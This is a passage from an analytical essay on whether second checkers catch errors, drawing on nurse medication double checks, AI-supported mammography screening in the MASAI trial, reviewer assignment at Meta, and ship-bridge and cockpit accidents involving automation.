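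The two-person rule for biometric matches is easier to defend than most such mandates. The verifiers act before anyone is stopped or arrested, so they can prevent a mistake by refusing a match, whereas refusing every option could not save the drone. Htin's objection would still apply if the verifiers could not tell two similar strangers apart in a blurred image, because they would be signing for a judgement they were unable to make. An agency could test this beforehand by mixing known false matches with real ones and counting how many of the false ones both verifiers confirm.

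## Double-checking in hospitals, cancer screening and software

The two-person rule for biometric matches does not yet apply, but nurses, radiologists and software engineers have checked each other's work for decades. They do it every working day, often under time pressure and mostly outside experiments.

### Two nurses and one dose

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the first nurse gives it, especially if a mistake could do serious damage. In *A national survey of inpatient medication systems in English NHS hospitals*, 97 percent of the hospitals that answered required a double check for injected chemotherapy, 85 percent for intravenous medicines and 83 percent for children's doses.

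Johanna Westbrook and colleagues studied double-checking at a children's hospital in Sydney. Over 22 weeks in 2016, observers trained in nursing or pharmacy followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each child received and how the nurses checked it, but did not see the patients' charts. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared these records with the charts. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except giving a dose at the wrong time. They judged that most errors could have caused only minor harm.

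Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses. Both nurses had to verify the prescription, the calculation and the prepared medicine without telling each other what they expected to find. Nurses completed a double check for 94 percent of the doses, so an audit of signatures would probably have shown excellent compliance. But only 36 checks, covering 1 percent of the doses, were independent. The others were primed, meaning one nurse gave the other at least one detail that the second nurse should have verified herself.

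A check counted as primed if the nurses shared a single detail, even if they verified everything else separately, and the researchers did not measure how much priming took place. The 1 percent figure therefore does not show that nearly all the other checks were mere formalities.

| Doses observed | Number | Errors per 100 doses | Doses with at least one error | Doses with a potentially moderate or serious error |
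|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check required, double-checked | 3,332 | 72 | 40.5% | 11.3% |
| Check required, missing or incomplete | 231 | 71 | 42.4% | 13.4% |
| Check optional, double-checked | 416 | 29 | 26.2% | 7.5% |
| Check optional, single-checked | 1,161 | 37 | 33.7% | 6.6% |

Where policy required a double check, doses that had one contained about as many errors as doses that did not. Westbrook concluded that primed checks gave no additional safety benefit. The data are less decisive, because only 231 doses went without a full double check, and some of those had a partial one. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the results are compatible with double checks reducing the share of doses with an error from 42 percent to about 32 percent, or raising it to about 47 percent. They rule out a benefit close to that of independent checks. If a second nurse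 had independently caught 70 percent of the errors, only about 13 percent of doses would still have contained one.

The study cannot show whether independent checks work. Only 43 of the observed doses were checked independently, including seven where the check was optional, so the researchers grouped these checks with the primed ones and gave no separate error rate.

Nurses also double-checked about a quarter of the doses for which policy left the choice to them. These doses had fewer errors, and the difference was statistically significant. Westbrook suggests that a check may be more useful when a nurse judges it necessary. This is plausible, but the study does not establish that optional checks work better than required ones, because their estimated benefit lies well within the range of uncertainty for required checks. The reduction was also confined to minor errors. Before any adjustment,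 potentially moderate or serious errors were slightly more common among the doses that nurses chose to double-check.

### Riskier drugs get more checks

Across all doses in the Sydney study, those with a double check had about 67 errors per 100 and those without had 42. The hospital required checks for the drugs that were hardest to give correctly, and these had about twice as many errors as the others whether or not anyone double-checked them. A manager who saw only the totals could therefore wrongly conclude that double checks cause errors.

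Westbrook analysed required and optional checks separately, which removes most of this distortion but not all of it. A nurse who feels unsure about a dose may be more likely to ask for a check, and may be right to feel unsure, which would make double checks look less useful than they are. Double checks could also look more useful than they are, because nurses made fewer optional checks when multitasking, and a nurse with time to find a colleague may make fewer mistakes anyway. Westbrook could adjust for multitasking because the observers recorded it, but nobody recorded how unsure each nurse felt.

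Random assignment avoids this problem. In a simulation by Douglass and colleagues, which Westbrook describes, 43 pairs of intensive care and emergency nurses prepared medicines in a scenario with planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check found the errors, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check. The difference is encouraging, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. Some second nurses made things worse by hurrying the first nurse or by wrongly reassuring her when she voiced a concern.

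*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies but rated only three as good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses carried out the checks. Across the studies, nurses double-checked between 52 and 97 percent of doses. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they had distinguished independent checks from primed ones, and none measured whether double checks changed how much errors harmed patients. The review concluded that the evidence was insufficient, so double checks may still help.

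A double check that appears complete may cover very little. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. The most common step was checking the dosage, which fewer than half of participants did.

A later review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order, compare it with the prepared dose, and look at the first nurse's verification only afterwards. This would make the two checks less dependent on each other. However, the review relies partly on Westbrook's finding that primed checks brought no benefit, which is not evidence that independent checks work.

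### Two radiologists and a way to settle disagreements

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. Each decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German programme, in which the two radiologists read independently and a consensus conference or an arbitrator may make the final decision. With arbitration, one radiologist's suspicion leads to further discussion but cannot by itself cause a recall.

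If a third reader with the same skill settles every disagreement without knowing who said what, the result is the same as a majority vote among three. In the earlier example, a majority vote caught more faulty items than a single reviewer and raised fewer false alarms. Arbitration takes much less of the third reader's time, because that person reviews only the items on which the first two disagree, about 180 of the 1,000 in the example. A real programme will not match the example exactly, because real arbitrators know that a case is disputed and the first two readers may share blind spots.

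The measured benefit of the second radiologist is modest. A meta-analysis cited in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) found that double reading detected 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for roughly every 2,300 additional readings. According to Cymek, some individual studies found a small gain, one found none, and another found that additional false alarms outweighed the gain. She also cites a comparison in which blinding the second radiologist marginally improved detection and slightly increased false alarms.

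Two readers still miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70 percent in the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Some missed cancers don't show on the scan, but others can be seen in hindsight. Lång and colleagues report that, in retrospective studies, 20 to 30 percent of cancers diagnosed between screening rounds had shown highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram.

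### Replacing most second readings with AI

Radiologists are scarce in many countries, so screening programmes want to know whether they can do without some second readings. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) tested one way to reduce them. After each woman's scan, software randomly assigned her to standard double reading without AI or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara.

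Transpara gave each scan in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw every score. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists looked at only after reading the scan without them. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the riskiest 1 percent, except for obvious false alarms. Only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read alone, and they could still refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting of two colleagues. In both groups, when two radiologists read a scan, the second could see the first one's assessment, so the trial did not compare AI with blinded double reading.

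The table combines results from three publications. The figures for recalls and readings come from the 2023 safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered about 80,000 women. The other results cover all 105,915 women in the final analysis.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Human readings per woman | 1.16 | 2.08 |
| Women recalled | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
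| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group needed about 44 percent fewer human readings. The increase in detection that *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports for the full trial was statistically significant. In the safety analysis, the AI group had 44 more recalls and found 41 more cancers than the other group, and 1.5 percent of women in each group were recalled unnecessarily, so the increase did not come simply from recalling more women.

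Detection alone can be misleading, because some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening round is due. These cancers are typically more aggressive. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 12 percent fewer interval cancers in the AI group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* lists 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other.

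A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. The range of uncertainty runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI-supported method as no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent, and they narrowly did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that they also acknowledged the trial was too small to show that the method was better on this measure.

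The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed within the following two years if screening had missed them. Finding them early may have allowed gentler treatment, or it may have led some women to have treatment they did not need. The higher sensitivity does not settle this, because every cancer found by screening raises sensitivity, whether or not it needed treatment. Sensitivity also rose for invasive cancers considered separately, which is reassuring because these are the ones that can spread.

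MASAI shows that a programme can remove the second radiologist from about nine scans in ten without a large increase in interval cancers, if an AI system scores every scan, marks suspicious areas and sends the riskiest tenth to two radiologists. The trial didn't test single reading without AI, so it doesn't show what happens if a programme simply removes the second radiologist. It also didn't test double reading of every scan with AI, which might have found still more cancers.

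A rough estimate suggests that the loss from removing those second readings was small. In earlier retrospective studies of the same version of Transpara, scans that scored 10 contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers found by screening. If the additional cancers that a second radiologist finds are distributed the same way, double reading only those scans would miss about 0.05 of the 0.44 additional cancers per 1,000 women. However, second readers may mostly find less obvious cancers. If those resemble interval cancers, only 45 percent of which were in scans that scored 10, the loss would be about 0.24 per 1,000. Either loss is much smaller than the overall gain of 1.4 per 1,000 that MASAI found.

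The trial measured only the combined result, so it is unclear how the AI affected the radiologists' own effort. A radiologist reading alone might look more carefully because no colleague will look afterwards, or less carefully because the scan has a low score.

Other trials help separate the two changes. According to the review that reported MASAI's detection results, a Korean study of single reading found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.01 without it, which suggests that AI can help a radiologist who reads alone. In ScreenTrustCAD, another trial covered by the review, one radiologist plus AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. The radiologists did not see the AI's results, so their readings were independent of it, unlike those in MASAI. But two radiologists still read each scan alongside the AI, so the trial could not show how a radiologist reads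 when no colleague will read the same scan.

### Naming one reviewer at Meta

A mammogram goes to specific radiologists, but software engineers often send their work to a whole team. At Meta, at least one other person must accept an engineer's code change, and the engineer can ask either a named colleague or a team to review it. Asking a team is convenient when the engineer doesn't know who understands that part of the code, but each member may assume that somebody else will do the review.

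In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (2023), Rigby, Rogers and colleagues tested a remedy on 12,500 engineers, randomly divided into two groups. The test took place in spring 2023, before AI agents were writing much of the code that engineers review. When an engineer in one group asked only a team for a review, software also assigned an individual, chosen at random from the three people it ranked most suitable. In the other group, the request went only to the team.

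Naming an individual reviewer reduced the time in review by 11.6 percent. This measure includes waiting for a reviewer and the review itself, but not the time the author spends revising the code. Reviewers spent about as long looking at each change as before, so the improvement came from less waiting. Because of these results, Meta adopted the system for every change sent only to a team. When it announced this, one engineer worried that the assignments would take time away from other reviews. The researchers then looked at changes from the trial period that already had a named reviewer and found no significant difference in their time in review.

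This supports the idea that naming an owner can stop everyone from waiting for somebody else. But the software also chose people likely to know the code and alerted them personally, so the trial did not isolate the effect of naming an owner. Better matching alone probably doesn't explain the result. In an earlier trial covering 82,000 code changes, Rigby and colleagues introduced a much more accurate system for recommending reviewers, and it did not significantly change review time. A third trial steered requests towards less busy reviewers. Code authors often ignored the top suggestion, apparently when that person knew too little about the code, and review times again stayed the same.

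None of the trials counted defects. The researchers monitored viewing time so that they could stop if people began approving changes without reading them, but the robot experiment showed that people can look for just as long and notice less. The result therefore shows that a named reviewer responds sooner, but not whether that person finds more mistakes than the volunteer who would eventually have come forward.

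It also doesn't show whether a second code reviewer is useful. At Meta, one acceptance is enough, so adding people to a request does not add required checks. Adding people may even weaken the review if the first to respond is also the least demanding. To find out whether two required reviewers catch more defects than one, a company would have to assign the number of required reviewers at random and trace later faults back to each change. Comparing past changes would risk the same error as combining all the doses in the Sydney study, because engineers are likely to ask for more reviewers when a change looks dangerous.

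### Independence, ownership, feedback and delay

Independent checks are much easier to arrange for scans than for medication doses. Screening software can hide the first radiologist's marks from the second, who may be in another room or working on another day. The Sydney policy required the second nurse to verify the dose in the first nurse's presence, where silence is awkward and mentioning the drug's name is natural. A detailed written policy did not overcome this. In software, a reviewer usually reads the programmer's explanation of a change along with the code, and so may come to share the programmer's misunderstanding of what the code does.

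How clearly responsibility is assigned also varies. Earlier research cited by Westbrook suggests that when two nurses sign for the same dose, neither may take full responsibility, or one may defer to a more senior colleague. In MASAI, when one radiologist read a scan alone, it was clear who had to decide whether to recall the woman. Rigby and colleagues made responsibility equally clear while still letting the rest of the team comment. More people were therefore allowed to review the work than were expected to, a distinction that organisations often don't make.

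Radiologists also get the best feedback. A biopsy shows whether a recall was justified, and an interval cancer lets them return to the earlier scan and see whether they missed something. Nurses rarely get comparable feedback, because most wrong doses cause no visible harm. One cancer centre in Singapore dropped compulsory double checks after staff had come to see them as a "ritualistic chant". Reported errors then fell from between six and eight a year to four. But observers in Sydney found dozens of errors in every 100 doses, so a handful of reports a year probably reflects what staff notice and write down, and is weak evidence of whether dropping the checks was safe.

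Each group faces different time pressure. In Sydney, a check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, not counting the time spent looking for her, while a sick child waited for medicine. Across the hospital, this added up to about 133 nursing hours a day. If the optional checks really caused the lower error rate, they took a little over an hour of nursing time for each error avoided, and most of those errors were minor. A screening mammogram can usually wait a day or two for a second reading, and a code change can wait while the existing version keeps running, although the engineer who wrote it may lose time. The second person can start from the original evidence when a delay matters little, but when it matters a lot, people save time by telling each other the answer.

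## Accidents on ships with a full bridge team

Investigators have published detailed accounts of three recent accidents in which several people on a ship's bridge missed the same thing. Only one, the loss of a New Zealand survey ship, directly involved automation. A helmsman was steering each of the other two ships, but the people nearby had much the same job as people watching an autopilot.

### Lights that looked like a quay

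Early on 8 November 2018, the Norwegian frigate Helge Ingstad was heading south through a fjord near Bergen at 17 knots (31 km/h) when it collided with the Sola TS, a loaded oil tanker that had just left its terminal. Nobody died, but the frigate ran aground and sank. The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019) reconstructs what each of the seven people on the frigate's bridge saw.

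The average age of the bridge team was 22. The officer of the watch was responsible for navigation, but a trainee officer was giving the steering orders for practice. An assistant, whose duties included monitoring the radar, was training a second person. The other three, a helmsman and two lookouts, were doing their national service.

The tanker's crew had left its forward-facing deck lights on so that they could secure equipment. From ahead, these lights hid the navigation lights that would have identified it as a ship. The tanker began moving away from the quay at 03:36, so slowly that the movement was hard to see.

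Between 03:45 and 03:53, one officer of the watch handed over to the next. They stood at the radar and discussed whether the lights came from a quay, a fish farm or a platform. At some point the outgoing officer had selected a symbol on the display and read the name Sola TS, but the incoming officer either wasn't told or didn't take it in. Both concluded that the object was stationary, so neither set the radar to track it. The system gave collision alarms only for tracked objects, so their mistake also meant they would get no alarm. As the handover began, the tanker's pilot announced its departure on a radio channel that the frigate's crew was monitoring, but none of them registered the message.

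| On the frigate's bridge | What they took the lights to be | What else occupied them |
|---|---|---|
| Officer of the watch | A fixed object near the shore | Three ships approaching on the port (left) side; supervising the training |
| Trainee officer | Part of the shore | Taking bearings to check the ship's position |
| Assistant | A square platform | Teaching the trainee assistant |
| Trainee assistant | Did not identify a ship | Plotting the bearings |
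| Port lookout | A quay | Watching the three approaching ships |
| Starboard lookout | A quay | Away at a meal until 03:59 |
| Helmsman | A moving ship | Steering |

After taking the helm at 03:48, the helmsman was the first to realise that the floodlights belonged to a ship, but assumed that a lookout had already reported it and that the officers could see it on their screens. Conscripts on the bridge told investigators things like "I don't keep track of it, as it's not my job".

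This only partly resembles the diffusion of responsibility in Darley and Latané's experiment. The students there knew that someone was in trouble, whereas the helmsman knew that the lights were a ship but thought it would pass safely to starboard (the right) and that the officers had planned it that way. The helmsman became worried and stood up to steer with both hands at 04:00:36, only 39 seconds before the collision. The helmsman's knowledge would have been most useful several minutes earlier, when it did not seem worth mentioning.

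The others had not simply copied the two officers. The trainee officer had not followed their discussion, and the port lookout had separately reached a similar conclusion after looking through binoculars. They were all looking at the same dazzling lights, which Yellman would call a common cause, so keeping their judgements separate would not have helped much. The radar gave different evidence, and by 03:59 it showed the supposed quay about 950 metres from land. The officer of the watch noticed a gap but attributed it to the frigate drawing closer.

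People outside the frigate had understood the danger sooner. At 03:57:25, with the ships 2.7 km apart, the tanker's pilot asked for the name of the approaching vessel. The frigate was not broadcasting its identity, and the traffic centre on shore could not supply the name because its operator had logged the frigate's arrival but not tracked it. The operator remembered the frigate more than two minutes after the pilot first asked. At 04:00:08, the pilot told the frigate to turn to starboard immediately. The officer of the watch refused, believing the call came from one of the three ships to port and that a turn would take the frigate too close to the platform.

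A simulation commissioned by the investigators found that full rudder to starboard would probably have avoided the collision if the frigate had begun the turn at least 38 seconds before impact, or by about 04:00:37. The officer therefore had 29 seconds after the pilot's instruction to give up a belief that had seemed sound since the handover, and nobody had said explicitly that the lights were a tanker.

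The traffic operator is a clearer example of someone who saw the danger and left it to others. At 03:58:54, his radar showed the ships on course to collide. Once he heard them talking to each other, he assumed they would sort it out and did not want to intervene. He did not tell the frigate to act until 04:00:44, about seven seconds after its last chance to turn. An earlier call might not have changed the officer's mind, but it could have supplied the missing fact.

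Training on the frigate also had both benefits and drawbacks. Several people told investigators that having a trainee made a voyage safer, because there was one more person to keep watch and monitor the radar. That night, however, training two people took attention away from the traffic. The officer supervising the training had been cleared for the job for only eight months and had spent part of that time ashore. The starboard lookout's post was also empty for 18 minutes while people took turns to eat. Under navy instructions, a single lookout should watch the starboard side, but the investigators could not say whether following the instructions would have made a difference, since both lookouts had a good view ahead.

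### A breakdown that had not happened

On 5 October 2024, the survey ship Manawanui was mapping the seabed off Samoa when it ran onto a reef. Everyone survived, but the ship caught fire and sank. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* concluded that the crew had tried to turn away from the reef without first disengaging the autopilot.

The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in different directions. While it followed its survey lines, the officer of the watch alternated between autopilot and manual control. The recorded thruster movements suggest that the steering mode changed four times in about nine minutes, the last time to autopilot at about 18:13, when the ship was heading towards land.

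| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:14:47 | The officer tries to turn to starboard, but the thrusters do not follow |
| 18:15:57 | He tells his supervisor that he has no steering to starboard |
| About 18:16:34 | They decide to reverse the thrust |
| 18:16:55 | The supervisor calls the commanding officer to the bridge |
| 18:17:20 | She arrives and hears that full reverse is on and the ship is not stopping |
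| 18:17:59 | The ship hits the reef for the first time, at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:19:58 | Someone reports that the backup controls do not work either |
| 18:27:34 | Someone asks about taking the ship out of autopilot |
| 18:27:43 | The crew discuss having control again |

The crew had just over three minutes between the failed turn and the first impact. During the attempt to reverse, the thrusters received more power but kept pushing forwards, so the ship sped up from about 6 knots.

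The New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024) reports that the crew thought the thruster controls had failed. The first step in the procedure for such a failure was to make sure that the ship was under manual control, but nobody did this. When somebody finally raised the question, the crew regained control within about ten seconds.

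At least six people were on the bridge before the failed turn. The officer of the watch was in charge of the ship, and a supervisor stood by because the survey was close to a reef. The other four were a lookout, a survey system operator, the lead surveyor and an assistant to the navigator. These four could have noticed that the ship was not turning, but handling the ship was not their job. The officer and supervisor noticed within about a minute and said so, but they failed at the next of the four steps, understanding what was wrong.

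The supervisor had the authority to intervene but was poorly equipped to correct the officer. According to the New Zealand Defence Force, the supervisor had not completed all the thruster training, did not hold the navy's endorsement for this ship and did not understand its operation well enough to supervise. The navy had also not clearly defined the supervisor's role. The commanding officer lacked the endorsement too, and the officer of the watch had one despite not completing the required courses.

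The supervisor may also have distracted the officer. Less than half a minute after the last switch into autopilot, the two were discussing drills for machinery breakdowns. The officer later said a question from the supervisor had distracted him during the survey. The court thought the question should not have distracted him, but that the supervisor could have picked a better moment to ask it.

Lack of training does not explain why the mistake lasted so long. A properly trained and endorsed colleague arrived on the bridge with the commanding officer 39 seconds before the impact, and another endorsed colleague took over the thruster controls after it. But the people they joined were already saying that the ship did not respond to its controls, and were working through ways to restore propulsion. Two minutes after the impact, the first of these colleagues was checking the water behind the ship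 for obstructions. The newcomers probably accepted the diagnosis along with their tasks, much as a second nurse may accept a dose she has already been told. However, the recording shows only what people said, and after the impact they also had to search for damage and prepare to abandon ship.

The court heard competing explanations for the grounding and decided between them on the balance of probabilities. It inferred the mode changes from how the thrusters moved, and found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering failure.

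### An order nobody gave

The 333-metre container ship Maersk Shekou entered the Australian port of Fremantle in heavy squalls before dawn on 30 August 2024, with two harbour pilots on the bridge and four tugs attached. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Ineffective bridge resource management, distraction contributed to boxship's collision with Leeuwin* (2025), the lead pilot never gave the planned order for 10 degrees of port rudder to begin the turn into the inner harbour, and nobody else noticed.

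The last instruction the helmsman had received was to hold a heading of 083 degrees, almost due east. When the pilot used the engine and tugs to start the turn, the helmsman steered against them to stay on that heading. The ship continued towards the quay and hit a moored sailing ship, the Leeuwin II, bringing down its masts. Two of the sailing ship's crew were slightly injured as they escaped down the gangway, and containers struck the roof of a museum.

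The second pilot was supposed to monitor the lead pilot, but was on a non-essential phone call. The crew had been late attaching the last tug, which kept the lead pilot and others busy just as the ship reached the point where it had to start turning. The helmsman could feel or see that something was pushing the ship off its heading, but correcting for that is part of a helmsman's job in a squall. Only someone who knew the plan and was following the ship's position could recognise that the ship should no longer be steered straight ahead.

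A missing order gives no cue, like the events that the automated aid failed to announce in Skitka's flight simulations, so people notice the omission only if they are expecting an order. The bureau found that the team members did not share an understanding of the actions the passage required. Two pilots could have caught the error, but for that critical minute or so the ship effectively had only the pilot who had made it.

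The ship also entered the channel before sunrise, before all the tugs were secure, and in winds well above the limit, all of which breached the port's written procedures. The bureau did not find that each of these breaches directly contributed to the collision.

### One person on watch

A lone officer might have done no better in any of these situations. Someone alone on the frigate's bridge would have had fewer distractions but would have seen the same misleading lights, with nobody to correct a wrong guess.

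The international collision regulations require every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times, by sight, hearing and any other suitable means, but do not say how many people this takes. The international watchkeeping standards for merchant ships allow an officer to be the only lookout in daylight if conditions are safe and help is immediately available. A helmsman does not count as a lookout while steering, except on a small ship with a clear view all round from the wheel. The frigate's procedures similarly made the lookouts and the assistant responsible for reporting other ships. This lets a helmsman concentrate on steering, but it meant that the frigate's helmsman, the only person who had recognised the tanker, had no instruction to mention it.

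Some evidence supports requiring a second person on the bridge at night. In its *Bridge Watchkeeping Safety Study* (2004), the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents to merchant ships over about a decade. A third of the night-time accidents involved a lone watchkeeper, and a third of all groundings involved a tired officer who was alone on the bridge at night. A second person might have prevented some of these groundings just by keeping the officer awake, even without being good at spotting hazards. The formula for independent reviewers leaves out this benefit.

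These proportions do not show how much more dangerous a lone watch is, because that depends on how common lone watches are. If lone officers kept a tenth of all night watches but had a third of the accidents, their accident rate would be 4.5 times that of larger teams. If they kept half of the watches, it would be half that of larger teams. Ships with a lone officer also tend to have small crews and demanding schedules, so fatigue could explain part of any difference.

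The number of people on the bridge can also overstate how many are checking. The Accident Investigation Board Norway describes two groundings from 2008 in which a pilot was aboard. On the Federal Kivalina, the crew paid less attention to navigation after the pilot arrived, and in practice the pilot navigated alone and nobody checked the voyage. On the Crete Cement, the pilot failed to change course in time while the officer who might have noticed was busy with other tasks. A study that only counted the people present would classify both ships as having a team on the bridge, although one person on each was doing most of the navigating.

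### What accident reports leave out

Accident records for ships with a full bridge team include only the cases where the team failed. Suppose that lone officers and two-person teams each face 1,000 dangerous errors, and that lone officers catch 70 percent of them while teams catch 91 percent. The lone officers have 300 accidents and the teams have 90. An investigator who studied the 90 would find that both people missed the same thing every time, and could easily conclude that the second person was useless, because the files would not include the 210 accidents that the second person prevented.

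Comparing accident rates for large and small teams would not fully solve this problem. Captains often call more people to the bridge in narrow channels, heavy traffic or fog. Larger teams could therefore have more accidents per hour even if every additional person made the ship safer, just as the double-checked drugs in Sydney had more errors because they were harder to give. A fair comparison would need similar ships in similar waters and a record of the errors people caught.

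Accident reports are better at showing how a team can fail than how often it does. The Helge Ingstad report shows that someone can have the crucial information without knowing that colleagues lack it, but it cannot show whether this happens on one voyage in a hundred or one in a million.

Hindsight also makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Norwegian investigators repeated the voyage at night with the Sola TS and a sister ship of the frigate. Observers could see the tanker's sidelights through binoculars, but they knew they were looking for a tanker. The investigators warned that this experience did not apply directly to a crew who had no reason to study the lights. Similarly, anyone who reads the Manawanui timeline knows from the start that the autopilot is on. To the people on the bridge, a thruster that did not respond to the controls because of the autopilot looked much like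 one that had broken.

The frigate had no voice recorder, so the account of what people on its bridge noticed and assumed rests largely on interviews, which may contain errors of memory. This includes the helmsman's early recognition of the tanker. Recorders on the other two ships captured what people said, so the omissions there are easier to establish.

### Shared plans, spoken orders and challenges

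Bridge resource management is a set of practices for making full use of the people and equipment on a bridge. The maritime industry adapted it from training for airline crews. Its main aim is for the team to notice one member's error or omission in time to correct it.

Before a difficult passage, the team agrees on a plan that includes where each turn begins and what could go wrong. During the passage, the person in charge gives orders aloud, the helmsman repeats them, and someone checks that the ship responds. Anyone who sees a departure from the plan is expected to say so, and the person in charge is expected to correct it or explain it. The plan also makes it easier for junior members to speak up, because they can say that the ship has passed the turning point without claiming to be better navigators.

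In Fremantle, these practices could have revealed that an order was missing. If the lead pilot had announced the planned rudder angle and the point at which to apply it, the helmsman and the ship's officers would have known what to expect. Repeating orders back would not have been enough, since there was no order to repeat.

On the Helge Ingstad, the officer of the watch told the team about the three ships approaching to port and asked them to report anything else they saw. The officer thought the lights to starboard were a platform and did not mention them, because a fixed object seemed to need no attention. If the officer had said this aloud, the helmsman could have disagreed. People share problems more readily than assumptions that seem safe, but colleagues can correct an assumption only if they know about it.

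The bridge team also has to be able to hear anyone who speaks up. In 2014, a classification society, which inspects ships against technical standards, noted that noise from the frigate's ventilation made it hard for the bridge team to talk normally. The defence logistics organisation replied that the noise was within its limits and took no action.

The Manawanui is a harder case for bridge resource management, because its crew did talk. The officer reported the loss of steering, repeated that the ship was not doing what he wanted, and called for an emergency shutdown. The supervisor suggested other manoeuvres and summoned the commanding officer within about a minute of the first report. More assertive colleagues would have helped only if one of them had questioned the diagnosis. A procedure in which one person reads out the first step and another confirms it would have been more useful, because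 the crew could have checked the autopilot without first suspecting it.

There is little evidence that training changes what teams do. Paul O'Connor (2011), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Bridge Resource Management Training*, compared US Navy officers who had taken the navy's course with officers who had not, and found no significant difference in their knowledge or attitudes. This is discouraging for that course but does not rule out a benefit from better ones, such as courses that let teams practise in a simulator. Any effect on accidents is also difficult to measure, because accidents are rare and the International Maritime Organization has made the training compulsory for ships' officers, which leaves few comparable officers without it.

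Compulsory training for officers would not have covered the frigate's helmsman or lookouts. The Accident Investigation Board Norway recommended systematic training for the whole bridge team, but noted that teamwork is especially hard to build when members are constantly replaced. By the time the board published its findings, the navy had developed a programme for frigate teams, and three crews had completed it. The navy could test the programme by putting trained and untrained teams in a simulator, giving one junior member of each team information that the officer lacks, and measuring how long it takes to reach the officer.

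## Cockpits with two, three or more pilots

Some airliners fly with an extra pilot in the cockpit, who may be watching a trainee, waiting to relieve a colleague on a long flight or travelling as a passenger. This pilot usually sits on a jump seat behind the other two, with a view of the instruments but no controls. Two crashes and two emergencies show how much this pilot's value can vary.

### Two approaches that grew too slow

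Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800, was approaching Amsterdam on 25 February 2009 with three pilots in the cockpit. According to the official report, quoted in *Automation at Odds* (Lacagnina, 2010), the captain was acting as instructor, the first officer was gaining experience on the route, and a safety pilot was observing. All three were qualified to fly the aircraft.

According to the Dutch Safety Board (2010), the left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, began to show −8 feet. The autothrottle cut engine power as if the aircraft were about to touch down. The autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glidepath down to the runway, and the aircraft slowed. SKYbrary's *B738, vicinity Amsterdam Netherlands, 2009* reports that none of the pilots noticed the nose rising until a warning went off. They responded too late, and nine people died.

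The false reading appeared at 1,950 feet, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, and the crew added power just below 500 feet. At a normal rate of descent, three people would have had about two minutes to notice the falling speed. But air traffic control had lined the aircraft up close to the runway, so it joined the glidepath from above. An aircraft in that position needs little power while it descends and slows, so idle engines would not have looked wrong at first.

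Asiana flight 214 also had three pilots in the cockpit when it approached San Francisco on 6 July 2013, after more than ten hours in the air. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, a captain new to the Boeing 777 was flying, an instructor was the pilot monitoring, and a relief first officer was observing from the jump seat.

The trainee selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it doesn't control speed. SKYbrary's *B772, San Francisco CA USA, 2013 (LOC HF FIRE AW)* reports that none of the three pilots noticed the mode change. The aircraft slowed to as much as 30 knots below its target speed, and AIN's *Asiana 214* (2014) reports that neither pilot at the controls corrected the speed. The aircraft hit a sea wall short of the runway, and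 99 percent of the people on board survived.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the crew monitored the airspeed inadequately and delayed breaking off the approach after they realised they were too low and too slow. The contributing factors included fatigue, the instructor's inadequate supervision and Boeing's inadequate description of how the automatic systems worked.

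### Two emergencies with extra help

On 19 July 1989, the tail engine of United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart in flight and disabled all three hydraulic systems. The controls no longer moved the surfaces that steer the aircraft, but the pilots could still turn it by giving one wing engine more power than the other. The FAA's *McDonnell Douglas D-10* records that the crew had levelled the wings this way before anyone came to help.

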